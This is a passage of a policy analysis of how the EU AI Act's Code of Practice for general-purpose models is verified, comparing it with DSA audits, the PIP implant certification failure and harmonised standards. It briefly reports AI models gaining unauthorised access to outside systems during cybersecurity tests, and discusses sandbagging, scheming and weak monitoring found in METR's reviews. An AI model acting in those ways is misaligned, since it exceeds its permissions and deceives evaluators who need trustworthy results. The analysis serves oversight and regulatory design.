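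Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the points at which companies make such judgments, so that each company has to explain its choice at every point. This would make differences easier to find. But platforms already faced the same questions under the disinformation code, and their answers were still hard to compare because they supplied different kinds of evidence. A common list would probably work better if the AI Office also specified how to do a few calculations, such as counting refusals.

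### Scores for companies' safety documents

Several groups have compared AI companies' published documents with the Code or similar standards. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* matched passages from more than a dozen companies' documents to the safety measures in the Code's third draft. It gave no scores and was not meant to indicate legal compliance. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, compared the Code's governance measures with the policies of eight companies. In its *AI Safety Index* (December 2025), the institute concluded that companies' practices fell short of emerging standards, including the Code.

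Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI provide the most detailed scores. They assessed the twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each framework, they gave a score on every criterion, along with a supporting quotation, their reasoning and a suggested improvement. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

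A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so companies could close much of the shortfall without inventing new methods. The gap was largest for governance, where the median was 20% and the best combined practice scored 75%. For risk analysis, even the best combined practice scored only 39%, which may be because the methods are immature.

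These percentages don't measure compliance with the Code, because SaferAI used its own benchmark and a company could meet a Code requirement in a document that only the AI Office sees. But some findings concern Code requirements. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it used words such as "severe" without measurable conditions. The Code requires measurable risk tiers, so signatories should have had to improve on this, even though they still decide how much risk is acceptable.

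The study mainly checked whether commitments were present in what companies had written, so a company could score well and then ignore its framework. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study which found that AI companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments inconsistently. They did best on labelling AI-generated content, such as by watermarking, and worst on securing model weights. The poor result on model weights may partly reflect secrecy, because outsiders can't inspect a company's security the way they can look for a watermark.

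The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) looks beyond the frameworks. It grades nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public sources and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven experts graded each company in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades. Adherence to the Code is only one of the indicators, so it is possible to compare signatories with other companies:

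| Company | Signed the Safety and Security chapter | Safety framework grade | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | B− | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C | C |
| Meta | No | C− | D+ |
| xAI | Yes | D | F |
| Z.ai | No | D− | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D− | D− |
| Mistral | Yes | F | F |
| DeepSeek | No | F | F |

The three companies that scored highest on the index have all signed the Code, but so has Mistral, which scored lowest. Meta refused to sign and still scored higher than two signatories. Mistral got an F for its safety framework partly because it didn't publish one. The company may have sent the AI Office a thorough document, or it may not have had to, if none of its models counted as posing systemic risk. The index doesn't show which is true, and this is a serious limitation because most documents are confidential under the Code.

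Both scoring exercises rank Anthropic's framework highest, but a B− sounds much better than 34%. They used different standards and assessed documents from different dates, so neither figure means much by itself. The companies' rankings, and changes under the same method, are more informative. The institute kept 35 of its indicators from the previous edition and reports that xAI fell from fourth to seventh place while Meta rose from sixth to fourth.

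The choice of indicators also affects the result. The index considers whether a company answered the institute's own survey and endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence. Both might reflect a company's attitude, but neither is a safety practice, and a regulator would not want to base a compliance finding on them.

### Whether a simple test exists for systemic risk

The hate speech exercise produced comparable figures because outsiders sent similar notices to every platform, recorded the results themselves and repeated the process. The removal rate was a narrow measure, but people could see when it fell. Figures in the disinformation reports were not comparable, because each platform largely chose what evidence to supply about itself.

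Researchers can run a similar test for some misuse risks by sending every model the same harmful requests and counting how many each one answers. The Future of Life Institute's index already uses several public safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). These tests share a weakness with the removal rate, since a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Testers can correct for this by adding harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how anthrax vaccines work. This is much easier than planting lawful posts in a hate speech test, because nobody loses anything if the model wrongly refuses.

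A good refusal rate would still leave much of the risk unmeasured. A skilled attacker may find a phrasing that the test did not include, and people inside the company may have access to a version of the model without the same safeguards. The refusal rate also cannot show how likely a rare disaster is.

Loss of control is harder to test in this way. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) used language models to sort 194,955 questions from widely used benchmarks by the capabilities and tendencies relevant to the AI Act. None covered evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. The study dates from August 2025 and covered only public benchmarks. Companies run their own tests for some of these abilities, and the 2026 index praises Anthropic's evaluations of autonomous research and scheming (a model secretly pursuing its own goals). But the results are difficult to compare when each company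 designs its own test.

If a common test were published, developers could train their models on the questions, deliberately or by accident, and a detailed test of biological weapons knowledge could help an attacker. A model might also detect the test and perform below its actual ability, a behaviour called sandbagging. The AI Office could keep the questions secret and replace them regularly, but outsiders would then have to trust its results.

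There is therefore no simple test for systemic risk as a whole. A closer equivalent of the hate speech exercise would measure how companies respond to warnings. Independent testers could find comparable flaws in each company's safeguards, report them through the channels the Code already requires for incidents, and record how long the company took to reply and whether its fix worked. Repeating this twice a year would give the public comparable figures on at least one part of safety. The exercise would not cover models that a company uses only internally or the security of its model weights, so the AI Office would still depend on company documents or its own inspections for those.

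## Outside checks by certifiers, monitoring bodies and auditors

Regulators rarely have enough inspectors to verify every company's documents, so EU laws often give part of the job to private checkers. The company usually chooses and pays the checker. A certifier that finds too many faults may lose the customer to a more lenient competitor. But it also has reasons to be strict, because customers value a certificate only if they trust the certifier, and a court may hold the certifier liable for careless work. Which pressure is stronger depends partly on the rules, which vary considerably.

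| Checker | What it checks | Who chooses it | Which public body approves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notified body | Whether a product or factory meets EU product law | Manufacturer | National authority |
| GDPR monitoring body | Whether companies keep to a data protection code | Association behind the code | Data protection authority |
| DSA auditor | Whether a large platform meets its legal duties and code commitments | Platform | None |
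| External evaluator under the AI Code | What a model can do | Developer | None |

### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was a French company that sold breast implants around the world. EU law required a notified body, a private certifier appointed by a member state, to approve the manufacturer's quality system, but did not require a government agency to approve the implants. PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a large German certifier.

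For years PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel described in its paperwork. TÜV visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, but it announced every visit in advance, and staff hid the industrial gel beforehand. TÜV reviewed PIP's quality procedures but did not test finished implants or check the company's business records. The fraud surfaced in 2010, when the French medicines regulator inspected the factory after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures.

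Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who received PIP implants in 2008, had them removed in 2012. PIP was insolvent by then, so she sued TÜV for €40,000, as the law firm Bristows recounts. She argued that TÜV could have detected the fraud by reviewing business records, testing implants and making unannounced visits. National courts disagreed about such claims. According to the National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*, a court in Toulon found TÜV liable to French victims in 2013, whether or not PIP had deceived it, while every German court that had heard a PIP case ruled the other way.

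Germany's highest civil court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the law required of a notified body. In February 2017 the Court ruled in *Schmitt* (C-219/15) that TÜV Rheinland, the notified body in the case, had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or look at business records. If it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, however, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. Palmer and Campbell (2017) explain in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* that the Court also confirmed that a notified body's work is meant to protect the people who receive the device, but left national courts to decide whether those people could claim damages.

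Under the ruling, a certifier had to investigate thoroughly once it had grounds for suspicion, but one that announced its visits and tested no products was unlikely to find such grounds. Medtech Insight's *EU Court Ruling Throws Confusion On Need For Notified Body Unannounced Inspections* reported uncertainty about whether certifiers still had to make surprise visits, which the Commission had recommended in 2013.

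The national cases ended differently. Germany's highest civil court rejected Schmitt's claim in June 2017. In France, an appeal court cleared TÜV in 2015, but France's highest civil court overturned that decision in 2018. The Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV negligent in 2021, eleven years after the fraud became public. Van Leeuwen (2017), in *PIP Breast Implants, the EU's New Approach for Goods and Market Surveillance*, sees the disagreement between courts as a sign that it is hard to connect rules on checking products before sale with liability for the harm they cause afterwards.

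The EU's 2017 medical devices regulation, which has applied since May 2021, closed much of the gap. As adopted, it required a notified body to audit a manufacturer every year and to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years, testing a sample of products during the visit. For the riskiest devices, including breast implants, the notified body also had to check, where appropriate, that the manufacturer had bought enough of the approved material for the devices it had made, a check PIP would have had difficulty passing. The regulation also brought experts from the Commission and other member states into the assessment of notified bodies, so they were no longer overseen only by authorities in their own country.

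### Monitoring bodies for data protection codes

Article 41 of the GDPR deals with the checker's independence more directly. A data protection authority must accredit the body that monitors a code, and the body must show that it is independent, competent and free of conflicts of interest. If a company breaks the code, the monitoring body must take appropriate action, such as suspending or excluding the company, and inform the authority. A monitoring body that neglects this duty can lose its accreditation and be fined up to €10 million or 2% of its turnover, whichever is higher.

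The best-known example is SCOPE Europe, which has monitored the EU Cloud Code of Conduct since 2021 and now also monitors the Data Pro Code, according to its *4 years of accreditation*. It assesses a cloud service when the service joins, once a year afterwards and whenever it sees a reason to. JD Supra explains that a service can reach one of three levels of compliance, depending on how much evidence the supplier submits. The levels show customers how thoroughly SCOPE Europe has verified a service, which a pass-or-fail result would not.

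Accreditation has not completely separated the monitoring body from the industry. In a newsletter, SCOPE Europe (2022) described itself as the cloud code's monitoring body, "lead negotiator" and secretariat. An organisation that helped negotiate the code will understand it well, but it also has an interest in the code's success, and expelling a large supplier would damage it.

There seems to be no widely reported case of a monitoring body suspending or excluding a company under Article 41. This is only weak evidence that monitoring bodies are lenient, because they can get a company to correct a fault without announcing it, and companies that expect to fail may never apply. Monitoring bodies have also had few opportunities to suspend or exclude companies, because there are few codes. Only a small number are transnational, and a Commission report counted only six national ones, according to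 the EU Cloud CoC.

### Yearly audits of the largest platforms

The yearly audits under Article 37 of the DSA have produced a much larger public record. No public body accredits the auditors. The platform has to verify that its auditor is capable and independent, according to EU Reporter's *Commission adopts rules on independent audits under the Digital Services Act*. The auditor gives an opinion on each legal duty, which can be positive, positive with comments or negative, and must recommend improvements unless the opinion is fully positive.

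Three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 DSA audits, published in late 2024. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement* (Albert, 2025) reviewed all 19 reports and found that auditors mostly checked whether platforms had documented a process for managing systemic risks. Platforms must assess these risks before launching a feature likely to have a "critical impact" on them. Three auditors, for example, advised their clients to write clearer policies on when to do this assessment, but didn't decide whether any particular launch had needed one.

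In the second round, auditors again approved record-keeping more often than risk reduction. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers 23 reports. Opinions were fully positive in 87% of cases on the duty to keep the documents behind a risk assessment, but in only 30% on the duty to reduce the risks. Auditors reached no conclusion on the latter duty in 17% of cases. They can easily confirm that a file exists, but they have no settled benchmark for how much risk reduction is enough.

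KPMG reports "steady improvement", because negative opinions fell from 11% to 6% of opinions on individual duties. KPMG is one of the main DSA auditors, so it has an interest in the audits looking effective. Its percentages also appear to leave out duties on which auditors reached no conclusion, and at least one platform's results improved after it replaced its auditor.

That platform was X, formerly Twitter. Its first auditor, FTI Consulting, was the only one in the first round to give negative opinions on managing systemic risk. FTI found, among other things, that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation system and advertising affected those risks. X also claimed to have a separate assessment of data-related risks but could not produce it. X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, saying that the Commission was still investigating and might reach different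 conclusions. X then hired another firm, BDO.

The European Contact Group, an association of large accounting firms that includes BDO, had advised auditors to withhold their opinion in many cases where the Commission was already investigating the duty in question. The group says the Commission may hold important evidence the auditor has not seen. Albert suspects that auditors also fear legal or professional trouble if the Commission later contradicts them. In the first round, auditors withheld opinions on systemic risk for AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and in the second BDO did the same for X. Both reasons make sense from an auditor's point of view, but withholding opinions means that outside scrutiny stops where the regulator already suspects a breach.

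Auditors treated open investigations inconsistently. According to KPMG, X received no negative opinion on any single duty in 2025, but its overall result was negative because of the number of open investigations. For Facebook and Instagram, the auditor gave no overall opinion for the same reason.

The 2025 audits were also the first to cover the hate speech code, which seven large platforms had signed. Auditors gave overall opinions on only three. LinkedIn and Snapchat received positive opinions with comments, and YouTube received a negative one. The auditor of Facebook and Instagram gave no opinion because of the investigations, X's audit contained no separate results for the code, and TikTok's did not yet cover it.

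We can learn little from these opinions about how quickly platforms reviewed hate speech. The central commitment is to review illegal posts and possibly remove them. For this commitment, the auditors of LinkedIn and YouTube linked their opinions to their findings on the DSA's general rules about tools for reporting illegal content. YouTube may therefore have received a negative opinion because of faults in those tools, whether or not it met the two-thirds target. Auditors gave only positive opinions on the easier commitments, such as cooperating with other organisations and raising awareness.

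The disinformation code entered the audits a year later, in the 2025–26 cycle, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. Platforms began to publish the reports from that cycle in late 2026. Scott and Jahangir (2026) report in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that Pornhub again refused to introduce age verification across its site, arguing that it would drive people to less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI, rejected the argument and rated the company non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. This shows that a paid auditor can be strict and keep its client, but FTI's opinion alone did not change Pornhub's policy.

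One AI company, OpenAI, now comes under the same system because the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). OpenAI will have to commission a yearly audit of ChatGPT's compliance with the DSA, but the AI Code doesn't require a yearly audit of whether OpenAI keeps its commitments on the models behind ChatGPT.

### External evaluators under the AI Code

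The AI Code requires companies to have outsiders test their models. A DSA auditor checks whether a company has met its duties, while an external evaluator tries to find out what a model can do, for example whether it could help someone build a biological weapon. The evaluator does not check whether the company has encrypted its model parameters or given its risk managers enough authority.

The Decoder reported that the Code's first draft, in November 2024, asked for independent expert testing before release and named the AI Office as one possible tester. The final text makes the developer responsible for finding a qualified evaluator for each systemic risk, unless the model is similar in safety to an earlier one or an early search found nobody suitable. Such a search could be a public call lasting 20 business days. If it fails, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding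 whether the model's risks are acceptable.

Under Samwald and colleagues' appendix, an evaluator qualifies if it has expertise in the risk, has experience testing models, protects information properly and agrees to keep commercial secrets. The developer decides whether an evaluator meets these conditions. That discretion could matter most for loss of control. Few people have much experience with this risk, so a company could reasonably reject some applicants or use the shortage as an excuse.

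The rules on access are more demanding. The developer must give evaluators adequate access, information, time and resources. The Future of Life Institute (2025) lists the Code's examples, which include the model's internal activations, its chains of thought (the intermediate reasoning it writes before answering) and the version with the fewest safety measures. Evaluators need that version because testing only the public one may show that the model refuses dangerous requests, but not what it could do if someone got past the refusals. The developer also must not store or analyse the evaluators' inputs and outputs without their permission, which makes it harder to train the model on the test.

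In practice, outside evaluators often get less access than this, and the Code's examples don't oblige a company to provide every item. The Code's guideline of 20 business days for most evaluations is more concrete. If Larkfield, the invented developer, wanted to release its model Heron on 1 September 2027 and give evaluators the full period, it would have to hand over a nearly finished version by 4 August. To use the public call as well, Larkfield would have to start about a month earlier. A company in a close race with competitors would be tempted to shorten both periods.

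The Code also requires signatories to give an adequate number of external evaluators free access to their models after release, with an exception for similarly safe models. Because more than one evaluator can take part, a developer would find it harder to rely on a single lenient one.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Some developers voluntarily let outsiders assess their reasoning as well as their models. Anthropic, for instance, publishes risk reports that explain why it thinks its models pose a low risk of catastrophe. METR, a US non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, has reviewed several of these reports.

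In October 2026, METR published its assessment of Anthropic's argument about misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk had been low in July, but they believed this was mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

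The reviewers worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report, which was enough to judge the argument. It included examples missing from the public version, and these led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They did not inspect the underlying records for this review, so they could not establish whether the internal report was complete.

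Anthropic also had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes after receiving the company's comments. Readers can trust this review more because METR disclosed those terms. But a veto right makes published reviews as a whole harder to interpret, since the public might never learn of a review that a company had blocked.

Anthropic gave METR better terms for its next assessment, which covered the risk that AI systems could automate research and development. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published that November, the company supplied extensive non-public data along with the private version of the report. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose any redactions and say whether any finding depended on the redacted material. METR again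 agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

An outside review can also lead a company to reconsider its case. METR concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that an earlier report, from February 2026, did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. METR then wrote an updated review in anticipation of changes to the report, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version accordingly. METR had no legal power to demand this revision. Anthropic had invited the criticism, and a less willing developer could have chosen another reviewer.

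In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) doubts that the field is ready for audits in the usual sense. Cotra argues that companies don't make standardised safety claims that an outsider could confirm or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. DSA auditors had a similar problem with systemic risk, and many responded by checking paperwork. METR's reviewers gave their own judgment and explained how uncertain they were. That is more useful to a regulator, but it depends heavily on the reviewers' skill, and another group could reach a different conclusion from the same report.

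### Which features made the checks work

Access helps most when the checker receives material that the company has not selected. For example, in July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what its models did. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff assembling transcripts for METR in August came across a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Preparing the records for an outsider was enough to expose the gap, so METR did not have to find the incident itself.

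Unannounced checks matter for similar reasons. TÜV's announced visits gave PIP time to hide the evidence, and an AI developer that knows when and how outsiders will test its model could prepare a better-behaved version. An evaluator could guard against this by testing the released model again without notice and comparing the results. Inspectors could also adapt the medical devices rule on purchased materials by comparing a company's computing logs with the tests it reports, since 20 days of intensive testing should leave a record of roughly that much use. The AI Code's rules on external evaluation require neither check.

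Liability has had mixed effects. French courts held TÜV liable for not checking thoroughly enough, which gives other certifiers a reason to be thorough. DSA auditors seem to worry more about giving an opinion that later proves wrong, a risk they can avoid by giving no opinion. Liability is therefore more likely to help if it applies to skipped checks rather than to honest judgments about uncertain risks. The GDPR comes close to this by allowing authorities to fine a monitoring body that fails to act on violations. An AI evaluator that faced large damages whenever a model it had tested caused harm might refuse the work, and the developer could then claim that it had found nobody qualified.

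These outside checks work better if a public authority supervises the checkers. In the PIP case, government inspectors exposed a fraud that a private certifier had missed for years, and the EU then tightened its supervision of certifiers. Under the DSA, some auditors withheld opinions, and as of December 2025, when Albert was writing, the Commission had not formally addressed the practice. X was able to replace a critical auditor with one that followed it.

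The AI Code has no accreditation system for external evaluators, although the AI Office can evaluate models itself. Evaluators also need some supervision, because they can make dangerous mistakes. One outside partner built all four tests in which Anthropic's models reached real systems, and a misconfiguration had left the models connected to the internet. The AI Office could start by publishing a list of evaluators it considers qualified for each systemic risk. A developer that claimed it could find no suitable evaluator would then have to explain why it had rejected everyone on the list.

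## Harmonised standards: the presumption of conformity, the courts and delay

Certifiers and auditors need a text to check companies against. For many products sold in the EU, that text is a harmonised standard. The AI Act allows harmonised standards to replace the Code, and a company that follows one gets a presumption of conformity, which signatories of the Code lack. But standards take years to produce, and the Commission has checked them more closely since a court ruling in 2016.

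### From request to presumption

Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012), the Commission sends a request for a harmonised standard to one or more of three private organisations: CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, which specialises in telecommunications. The request states what the standard must cover and sets a deadline. Each recipient has a month to say whether it accepts.

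Experts then draft the text by consensus. Under a rule the EU added in 2022, only representatives of the national standards bodies may decide whether to accept a request or adopt a standard.

The Commission and the standards organisation assess whether the drafted standard matches the request. If it also satisfies the legal requirements it aims to cover, the Commission must publish a reference to it in the Official Journal "without delay". A manufacturer can use a finished standard that the Commission has not cited, but only a cited standard gives a presumption of conformity.

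A member state or the European Parliament can object to a standard before or after the Commission cites it. The Commission then decides whether to cite the standard, refuse or withdraw the citation, or add a restriction, which can remove the presumption for part of the text. Companies and campaign groups cannot formally object. The European Commission's *Executive summary of the evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2025) describes the objection process as too long, cumbersome and inefficient. A weak standard could therefore keep its legal effect for some time after an authority notices the problem.

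### Why companies follow voluntary standards

Manufacturers may ignore a harmonised standard and prove in another way that their products meet the law, but most have little reason to. They would have to design their own tests and persuade an authority that these were good enough, while a competitor could rely on the standard. The employers' federation BusinessEurope (2024) cites a study for the Commission which found that manufacturers use harmonised standards mainly to comply with EU law.

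Standards also make it easier to sell across borders. In 2014 the Court of Justice ruled against Germany for imposing extra requirements on construction products that harmonised standards already covered. Under some product laws, a manufacturer that applies the standards in full can assess its own product instead of paying a notified body. With advantages this large, a voluntary standard can become the normal way to enter a market.

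Products can still fail to comply when uptake is high. When the Commission proposed stricter market surveillance in December 2017, it reported that 32% of inspected toys and 58% of inspected electronics failed EU requirements on safety or consumer information. These figures probably overstate the problem, because inspectors look for suspicious products and some failures concern labels. But manufacturers assess many such products themselves, and the figures still suggest that self-declaration needs to be backed by inspections.

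### The James Elliott ruling

The 2016 ruling arose from a dispute over crushed rock that Irish Asphalt supplied to James Elliott Construction for a youth centre in Dublin. The centre's floors and walls cracked, and the builder blamed pyrite, a mineral that can swell. The contract required the rock to meet an Irish standard, which reproduced a harmonised European standard with rules on sulphur content. Ireland's Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether the EU court could interpret a text that a private organisation had written.

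In *James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* (2016), the Court of Justice held that it could interpret a cited harmonised standard. Such a standard "forms part of EU law" because it determines whether a product benefits from the presumption of conformity. Manufacturers could prove compliance by other means, but this did not cancel the standard's legal effects. The Court also stressed the Commission's control over the process, since the Commission starts the work, monitors it and decides whether to publish the standard's reference.

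The builder could still win its contract claim even if the rock met the standard. The Court ruled that the presumption exists to let products circulate freely in the EU. The presumption does not oblige a national court to treat them as fit for purpose in a dispute between buyer and seller, or to accept only the standard's test methods as proof. By analogy, an AI developer that followed a harmonised standard could still face a claim from a customer. The analogy is imperfect because the construction directive aimed only to remove trade barriers, while the AI Act also aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights.

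Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling reaches. The *Legal opinion on the European system of harmonised standards* (2024) argues that the phrase "part of Union law" concerns only the Court's jurisdiction to answer questions from national courts. The consumer organisation ANEC (2025) reads the ruling much more broadly and wants the 2012 regulation to state that the Commission is ultimately responsible for ensuring that standards comply with EU law, including fundamental rights. It argues that the Commission already assumes this responsibility in practice.

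### Free access to standards

The second ruling concerned who can read the standards. Public.Resource.Org, an American non-profit that publishes legal texts, and the Irish group Right to Know asked the Commission for four harmonised standards, three of them on toy safety. The Commission refused, arguing that disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN, which holds copyright in its standards. The EU's General Court upheld the refusal in 2021.

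On 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice set that judgment aside (FRA, *CJEU Case C-588/21 P / Judgment*). It found an overriding public interest in disclosing the four standards, because they form part of EU law and people need to be able to know the law. The standards bodies emphasised that the Court had left copyright protection alone, and CEN-CENELEC's *ECJ* (2024) describes it as "not in question".

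Both readings can be right, because the case was about access to documents that the Commission held. Someone who obtains a standard in this way does not necessarily gain the right to republish it. But standards bodies earn money by selling copies, so wider free access could threaten part of their income. The legal scholar Olia Kanevskaia alludes to this conflict in the title of a case note, *Is it really all about the money?*

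Free access would let researchers and journalists compare an AI developer's published tests with the standard without buying it. In its complaint to the Ombudsman, Corporate Europe Observatory argued that the two rulings also require openness about who drafts the standards, although the Court had ruled only on access to finished texts.

### Closer checks and slower citation

After *James Elliott*, the European Commission had good reason to check standards more carefully, since a bad one could now lead to a legal challenge. It told the Ombudsman that it had revised its template for standardisation requests and given its officials guidance on verifying standards before citing them in the Official Journal. It also moved the references to standards from the Journal's series for notices to its series for legislation.

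Industry blames these changes for much of the delay. *A European standardisation system fit for global influence* (2025), by the technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE, says that the changes after the ruling, combined with new requirements in the Commission's handbook on standards, caused "significant delays and uncertainty". In its 2025 evaluation, the Commission calls the new steps necessary but admits that they have made the process more burdensome and less efficient.

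The European Commission also found that a harmonised standard takes six years on average, three of them for drafting and building consensus. Extra checks before citation cannot explain slow drafting. The Commission lists other causes of delay, including recurrent quality problems in drafts, poor coordination and a growing number of laws that need standards. Some checks may also be slow because they find real faults.

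For AI, the Commission has tried to find such faults earlier. It previously relied on outside consultants to assess standards, and they often found problems so late that the drafters had to start revising again. The Commission told the Ombudsman that seven of its officials were observing the AI committee's work, five of them from the AI Office's regulation and compliance unit. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft AI standards. This earlier involvement should prevent some late rejections, but officials who have advised on a draft for years may find it harder to reject the final version.

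### Two laws that had to wait

The EU has postponed laws because the standards were not ready. For example, Delegated Regulation 2022/30 set cybersecurity requirements for internet-connected radio equipment, such as phones, smart watches and baby monitors. Manufacturers had to comply from 1 August 2024, but the standards were late, so the Commission moved the date to 1 August 2025.

The Commission cited the three standards, known as EN 18031, in January 2025, but with restrictions. One restriction applies to devices that let users choose not to set a password, which the standards could allow. A manufacturer that offers this option gets no presumption of conformity on that point and has to involve a notified body. The restrictions let most manufacturers use the standards without giving legal protection to a known weakness. They also left manufacturers only about six months to find out whether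 their products needed an outside assessment.

The AI Act's delay affects more products. The Commission requested standards for high-risk AI systems in 2023, before the Act was final, and replaced the request with an amended version in 2025. None had reached the Official Journal when it replied to the Ombudsman in February 2026. Five months later, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties that the standards were meant to support:

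| High-risk AI systems | Example | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used for purposes listed in the Act | Software that selects job applicants | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Part of products under other EU safety laws | AI in a medical device | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026). That was six days before the first duties would have applied.

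Late standards were only one reason for the postponement. The regulation's preamble also cites delays in setting up national authorities and the system for assessing products. And the postponement was part of a broader effort to reduce the burden of EU rules on companies, so some legislators may have wanted it even without these delays.

Some high-risk systems may never have to meet the requirements. If a company has sold at least one unit of a system before the new date of December 2027, it can generally keep selling the same model without complying, as long as it does not significantly change the design. This gives a company with a nearly finished product an incentive to release it before then. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030.

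The final regulation starts the duties on fixed dates. The Commission's original proposal of November 2025 would have started them once standards and other support were available, or on the dates in the table at the latest, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explains. Fixed dates give companies more certainty and give the people writing the standards less reason to expect that another delay will postpone the law. However, if the AI standards take the average six years from the first request, they will arrive in 2029, after both new dates.

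The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirms that the duties for general-purpose models took effect on schedule and that enforcement began as planned. Having a finished Code surely helped, but these rules were also easier to put into effect because they cover few companies and a single EU office supervises them.

### The standard and the Code compared

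Standards and the Code have opposite strengths on several points:

| | Harmonised standard | AI Code |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Experts in a standards committee; national standards bodies vote | Independent experts appointed by the Commission |
| Legal effect | Presumption of conformity for the duties it covers | A way to demonstrate compliance, without a presumption |
| Court review | Court of Justice can interpret it | Untested |
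| Speed | Six years on average | Ten months from the experts' appointment to publication |
| Revision | New draft, vote, assessment and citation | Review at least every two years; companies sign the new version |
| Public access | Usually for sale; disclosure on request since 2024 | Free online |

The Court might also agree to interpret the Code. In *James Elliott* it noted that it can interpret texts from outside the EU institutions, and even non-binding ones, if they implement EU law. But it based its decision on the standard's role in the presumption of conformity, and under the 2026 regulation, codes expressly have no such effect. The question could reach the Court if a company challenged a fine.

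### Whether a standard will replace the Code

The Commission does not appear to have requested harmonised standards for general-purpose models. Its two requests cover only high-risk systems. Article 40 of the AI Act requires it to request standards for models "as applicable", which leaves room for argument about when it must act. The July 2026 regulation required another request, but for standards that help companies meet the high-risk rules and other product laws together.

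Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* that the omission is deliberate, because the Commission wanted to test the Code first and use that experience in the standards. Companies could therefore lack legal certainty until at least 2030, according to Bertuzzi. Even 2030 would be faster than usual, since a standard requested in early 2027 and finished at the average pace would arrive in 2033.

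The Commission could also write detailed rules itself, called "common specifications". Under the European Commission's *Article 41*, a model that meets them gets the same presumption of conformity as one that meets a harmonised standard. They are a fallback for when standards organisations refuse a request or fail to deliver a suitable text, so the Commission would normally have to ask those organisations first. Common specifications could be quicker than standards, but the Commission would need enough technical expertise to write and update them.

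If a standard replaced the Code, the largest change would be to the burden of proof. Suppose Heron, a model from the invented developer Larkfield, passes every test in a cited standard, but the AI Office suspects that the tests missed a dangerous capability. The office would have to show that Heron fell short of the Act, instead of just asking Larkfield to justify its choice of tests.

Signatures would also lose most of their importance. Meta could follow the standard and get the presumption of conformity without signing anything. Companies could not withdraw, but they could still choose another way to comply.

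This equal treatment is one of the best arguments for a standard. In its *Standardisation request AI Act*, the European Commission expects standards to create equal conditions of competition, especially for small and medium-sized companies. A small developer with few lawyers would probably gain more from a clear list of tests than a large one that can afford to argue about what "appropriate" means. Certainty could also improve safety, because a company that knows which tests it needs can book evaluators and computing time in advance. In its evaluation of the standards system, the Commission concluded that the benefits outweigh the costs, but admitted that it lacked solid data.

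The certainty a harmonised standard gives companies is only valuable if the standard is right, and most harmonised standards cited in the Official Journal are more than five years old. A five-year-old standard for AI models would date from before the release of ChatGPT. Drafters could keep a standard current by requiring "state-of-the-art" tests, as the Code often does, instead of naming specific ones. Companies would then be back to arguing about what "state-of-the-art" means, and the standard would give them much less certainty.

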